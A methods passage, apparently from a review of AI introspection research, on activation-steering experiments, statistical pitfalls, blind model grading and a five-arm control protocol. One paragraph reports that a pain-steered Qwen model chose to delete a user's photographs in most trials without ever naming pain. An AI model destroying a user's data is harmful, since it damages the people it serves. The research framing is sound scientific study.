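One candidate is a preference that a model acquires in training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers asked models about such preferences in a separate conversation and compared the answers with the models' choices. Accurate descriptions appeared much later in training than the choices did. At one checkpoint, a model with no training in self-report scored 0.92 on its decisions and 0.83 on how faithfully it described them.

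The choices are a record independent of the report, much like the old description of an aura. But a preference is a lasting disposition, and a model could store a description of it separately, as in Morris and Plunkett's example of the risk-seeking model. The researchers therefore also tested whether the choices and the descriptions have a common cause inside the model.

Passing states are closer to an aura. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their own states during conversations with probe readings. Steering along emotional directions moved the ratings as expected, but the ratings weren't specific to one state, and asking for them disturbed the states being rated. Researchers should therefore measure the state before asking the model to rate it.

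In an artificial aura test, a researcher could show the model questions it answers confidently and questions on which it is split between two answers, labeling the groups A and B without explaining the difference. The researcher would then record activations on new questions from one group, copy them into the model as it processes a neutral sentence, and ask it whether the sentence belongs with A or B. Both groups must cover the same subjects, or the model could match the topic instead. Success wouldn't prove that the model could detect its own uncertainty, but it would link the answer to a state that occurs without intervention.

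Behaviour can also show that an injected state has consequences. When steered with the pain direction, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in 80 to 83 percent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 percent under a sadness vector of the same length. Its outputs named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. The choices show that the vector had a specific effect, but they don't establish how to describe the state correctly.

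### Choosing the best setting

Suppose a model outputs "yes" on 5 percent of trials whatever the researcher does. The researcher tries 60 combinations of layer and strength, with 50 trials each, and reports the best one. About half the time, that combination will have a detection rate of 14 percent or more.

To avoid this, researchers should choose the setting on one set of trials and report results from another. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength with one set of candidate words, then tested the models on sets that shared no tokens with it. Singh and colleagues reran their best settings to get fresh answers, which removes the luck in individual answers, but a setting can still happen to suit the concepts used in the search. In *SteerCheck* (2026), researchers recorded a hash of each steering vector before they looked at any test results. A hash is a short code that changes if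 the vector does, so recording it makes a disappointing vector harder to replace later.

Researchers should also publish results for every setting they tried, because a single figure can mislead even when it isn't due to chance. Rubin and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model which of nine sentences contained the vector. It was right 89.6 percent of the time with the vector at layer 0, but only 37.7 percent at layer 6 with the same relative strength. They disclose that they chose their main setting after seeing the wider search.

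Experimenters also need to set the number of trials in advance. In the OWMI experiments, Ferrara found a d′ of 0.54 for Mistral after 68 pairs of trials and 0.37 after 74. In a larger run of 3,646 pairs, d′ was 0.02. An experimenter who stopped after 68 pairs could have published a promising result.

The number of comparisons matters for the same reason. The condition in which Llama reported a change in eight pairs was one of 108. If each condition had produced eight disagreements by chance, there would be about a one-in-three probability that all eight favoured the vector in at least one condition. The true risk is much lower because the two reports almost always agreed, but readers can judge this only because Ferrara reports the number of conditions.

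### Incoherent answers

Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers from their detection rates. They kept an injection strength only if at least 5 percent of answers were coherent at every layer. At that minimum, 100 trials might produce five coherent answers, of which two are "yes". The detection rate would then be 40 percent, although only 2 percent of trials produced a coherent "yes".

They also required the detection rate to peak at 25 percent or more. For Llama, they had tried strengths 3 to 11, and this rule left 7 to 10. The rule uses the result to decide which data to keep, so it favours high detection rates.

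Dropping trials with after-discharges is safer than dropping incoherent answers, because neurologists can see an after-discharge in the recording whatever the patient says, while incoherence is judged from the answer itself. A closer equivalent would be to test each vector and strength on a neutral writing task first, and exclude the settings that garble that text before collecting any reports.

Some answers will still be unusable. If *y* is the share of all trials with a usable yes and *u* the share with an unusable answer, the detection rate lies between

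*y* and *y* + *u*

Researchers should report both limits for every condition, because the gap between them can be large. Across Ferrara's experiments that kept the vector on while the model answered, and their controls, 12,309 of 31,200 reports contained no usable category. Ferrara had another model label these reports, which avoids dropping them but may introduce grading errors.

### Grading by another model

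Blind scoring is easy to arrange when the grader is a model, but researchers don't always do it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa graded answers with a list of key phrases and with GPT-4o-mini. They told GPT-4o-mini whether an injection had taken place, and used its verdict whenever it was available. A grader that knows an injection took place may be more likely to count an ambiguous answer, such as "something may be slightly off", as a detection.

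Blind grading is harder when the question is whether a model named the right concept, because the grader has to know the concept. Researchers can split the job between two graders, with one recording whether the answer claims a detection and which word it names, and the other comparing that word with the injected one. Ferrara used a blind judge from a different model family for some of the answers in the pain study. Using a different family also makes it less likely that the judge shares the subject's habits.

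Graders also make mistakes on steered text. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a grading model's scores for 1,200 steered continuations with the researchers' own, which they gave without knowing which model or method had produced each text. Agreement was adequate on whether the text contained the concept and whether it was fluent, but weaker on whether it followed the instruction. In 176 cases, the researchers rated the connection to the instruction as weak where the model rated it as strong, and errors that mostly go in one direction don't average out.

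*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, a grader recognises a share *s* of the real yes answers and wrongly marks a share *f* of the other answers as yes. If it marks a share *q* of all answers as yes, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For example, suppose *s* is 90 percent and *f* is 5 percent. If the grader marks 14 percent of answers as yes, the true share is about 10.6 percent. If it marks 5 percent, the true share is zero. Researchers need humans to grade a sample from every condition, because a grader that is accurate on normal text may be less accurate on steered text. It's simpler to avoid the grader where possible, as Zou and colleagues did by scoring only the first token.

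### Thousands of trials on one subject

Lederman and Mahowald's 61,575 injected trials on Qwen come from 821 concepts, 15 layers and five strengths in one model. Trials that use the same concept tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than a trial with a new concept. If there are *N* trials in total, *m* for each concept, and *ρ* is the correlation between trials with the same concept, the effective number is roughly

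N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 concepts, 200 trials for each and a correlation of 0.2 between trials of the same concept, the 10,000 trials give about as much information as 245 independent ones. A detection rate of 40 percent would then have a margin of error of about 6 points, instead of the 1 point expected from 10,000 independent trials. The correlation could easily be higher, since Gemma detected "trees" almost every time and never detected "monuments".

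Stimulation research has the same problem. Suthana, Aghajan and colleagues (2018), in *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation*, reviewed studies of memory and found that many treated several observations from one patient as independent. They recommend mixed models, which allow each patient to have a different baseline. For an injection experiment, such a model might be

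logit P(yes) = a + b × injected + (offset for the concept) + (offset for the wording)

where *injected* is 1 on real trials and 0 on sham trials, and *b* is the average effect of injection. The effect can also vary between concepts, which needs a second set of offsets.

Error bars alone don't show which unit was varied. In *Latent Introspection*, the error bars for the noise control show how results varied between ten versions of the vectors for the same nine concepts, so they don't measure how well the result would hold for other concepts.

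An experiment on one model has a single subject, regardless of how many trials it includes or how the statistics are adjusted, so its results are about that model. Researchers should repeat an injection experiment in an unrelated model for the same reason that Murphey and Maunsell trained two monkeys. Four versions of Qwen don't count as four unrelated subjects, because they probably share much of their training.

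### What to report

Suthana and colleagues wrote their guidelines because the memory studies were so hard to compare. Of the 20 they list, ten reported that stimulation improved memory, one of them only as a trend, and eight reported that it impaired memory. The studies differed in electrodes, current, timing and tasks, and many left out basic details. Most of their requests have a direct equivalent for models:

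| Suthana and colleagues ask for | An injection experiment should report |
|---|---|
| The position of every electrode contact | The exact model version, the layer and the tokens that received the vector |
| Current, pulse length, frequency and charge density | The vector's relative strength and its effect on neutral text |
| Timing relative to the task | Whether injection continued during the question and the answer |
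| Whether patients noticed the stimulation | Answers to a question that doesn't mention injection |
| Raw results for each patient | Results for each concept and each wording |
| Data affected by epileptic discharges | Incoherent answers in each condition |
| Every hypothesis tested | Every layer, strength and prompt tried |

Charge density shows why the strength needs care. It is the current multiplied by the length of the pulse and divided by the area of the contact. Without the area, readers can't tell how concentrated the current was. The number *α* has the same problem. In Lindsey's experiment, strength 4 means four times the original vector, whose length can differ between concepts and layers. In Rubin's, it means four times the length of a typical activation. Researchers can make the two comparable by reporting

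relative strength = |αv| / |h|

where |h| is the typical length of an activation at that layer. They should report *J* on neutral text as well.

### A protocol with five arms

The pain study combines many of these controls, including sham trials, random vectors matched for impact to within 3 percent, and a control in which the steered model judges the emotional tone of someone else's neutral passage. With the vector on during the answer, the models named pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often when asked about themselves than when asked about the passage. For sadness and fear, the gap was 2 to 30 points in 6 of 20 comparisons. Without the passage control, Ferrara couldn't have told how much of a model's report about itself came from a general effect of steering on judgements about emotion.

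A yes-or-no experiment on injected thoughts could use five arms:

- **Sham:** the detection question, with no vector.
- **Injection:** the same question, with a concept vector.
- **Random vector:** the same question, with an impact-matched random vector.
- **Prompt-only:** the same question after a passage that brings up the concept, with no vector.
- **Unrelated question:** the concept vector, with a different question whose correct answer is no.

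The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Use a separate set of concepts to choose the layer, strength and wording. Find an unrelated question that resembles the detection question in length, layout and plausibility, and that the model answers with yes equally rarely without injection. Then fix all of these choices.
2. For each test concept, adjust a random vector until it has the same *J* on neutral text as the concept vector. Write a passage that moves the activations towards the concept about as far as the injection does.
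3. Run 400 new concepts once in every arm. Start every prompt with a passage of the same length, but let it concern the concept only in the prompt-only arm. Where there is a vector, add it during the passage and remove it before the question.
4. Score the first word of the answer, and count unusable answers separately.

Using each concept once per arm prevents repeated trials from inflating the sample. The researcher should then repeat the whole experiment with several wordings and at least one unrelated model.

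These are three invented sets of yes-rates:

| Arm | Yes to anything | Yes to any oddity | Yes to the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Injection | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Random vector | 39% | 37% | 8% |
| Prompt-only | 3% | 31% | 4% |
| Unrelated question | 38% | 5% | 4% |

An experiment with only the first two arms would give a d′ of 1.8 in all three cases.

If the model says yes to the unrelated question almost as often as to the detection question, the researcher can conclude that the vector makes a yes more likely, but has no evidence that the model detected it. A forced-choice test could show whether the model can detect the vector despite this bias.

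A random vector and an ordinary passage produce nearly as many yes answers as the concept vector, and the unrelated question rules out a general yes-bias as the main explanation. The researcher can conclude that the model's answer to this question depends on something being unusual, but should not call this the detection of injected thoughts. The yes rate is 3 points higher with the concept vector than with the random vector, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to +10, so a small effect specific to the concept vector remains possible. It is 9 points higher than with the passage, with an interval from about 2 to 16. That difference could reflect some ability to identify the source, or the passage may have been less conspicuous.

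If the concept vector produces at least 32 points more yes answers to the injection question than any other arm, then neither an equally disruptive random vector nor the same concept in the text has the same effect. If the concept vector also doesn't raise yes answers as much on the other question, the researcher can conclude that specific information about the injection reached the model's report about its own processing.

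This result would be stronger than any yet published from a yes-or-no test, but it wouldn't rule out causal bypassing, so the researcher would still have to trace the route inside the model. Identification of the concept also needs its own test.

Real results will often fall between these patterns, so the researcher should report the size of each gap with its confidence interval, not just the closest pattern. If every arm stays near 2 percent, none of the three conclusions follows, and the researcher needs a positive control, such as a copy of the model trained to report the same injections.
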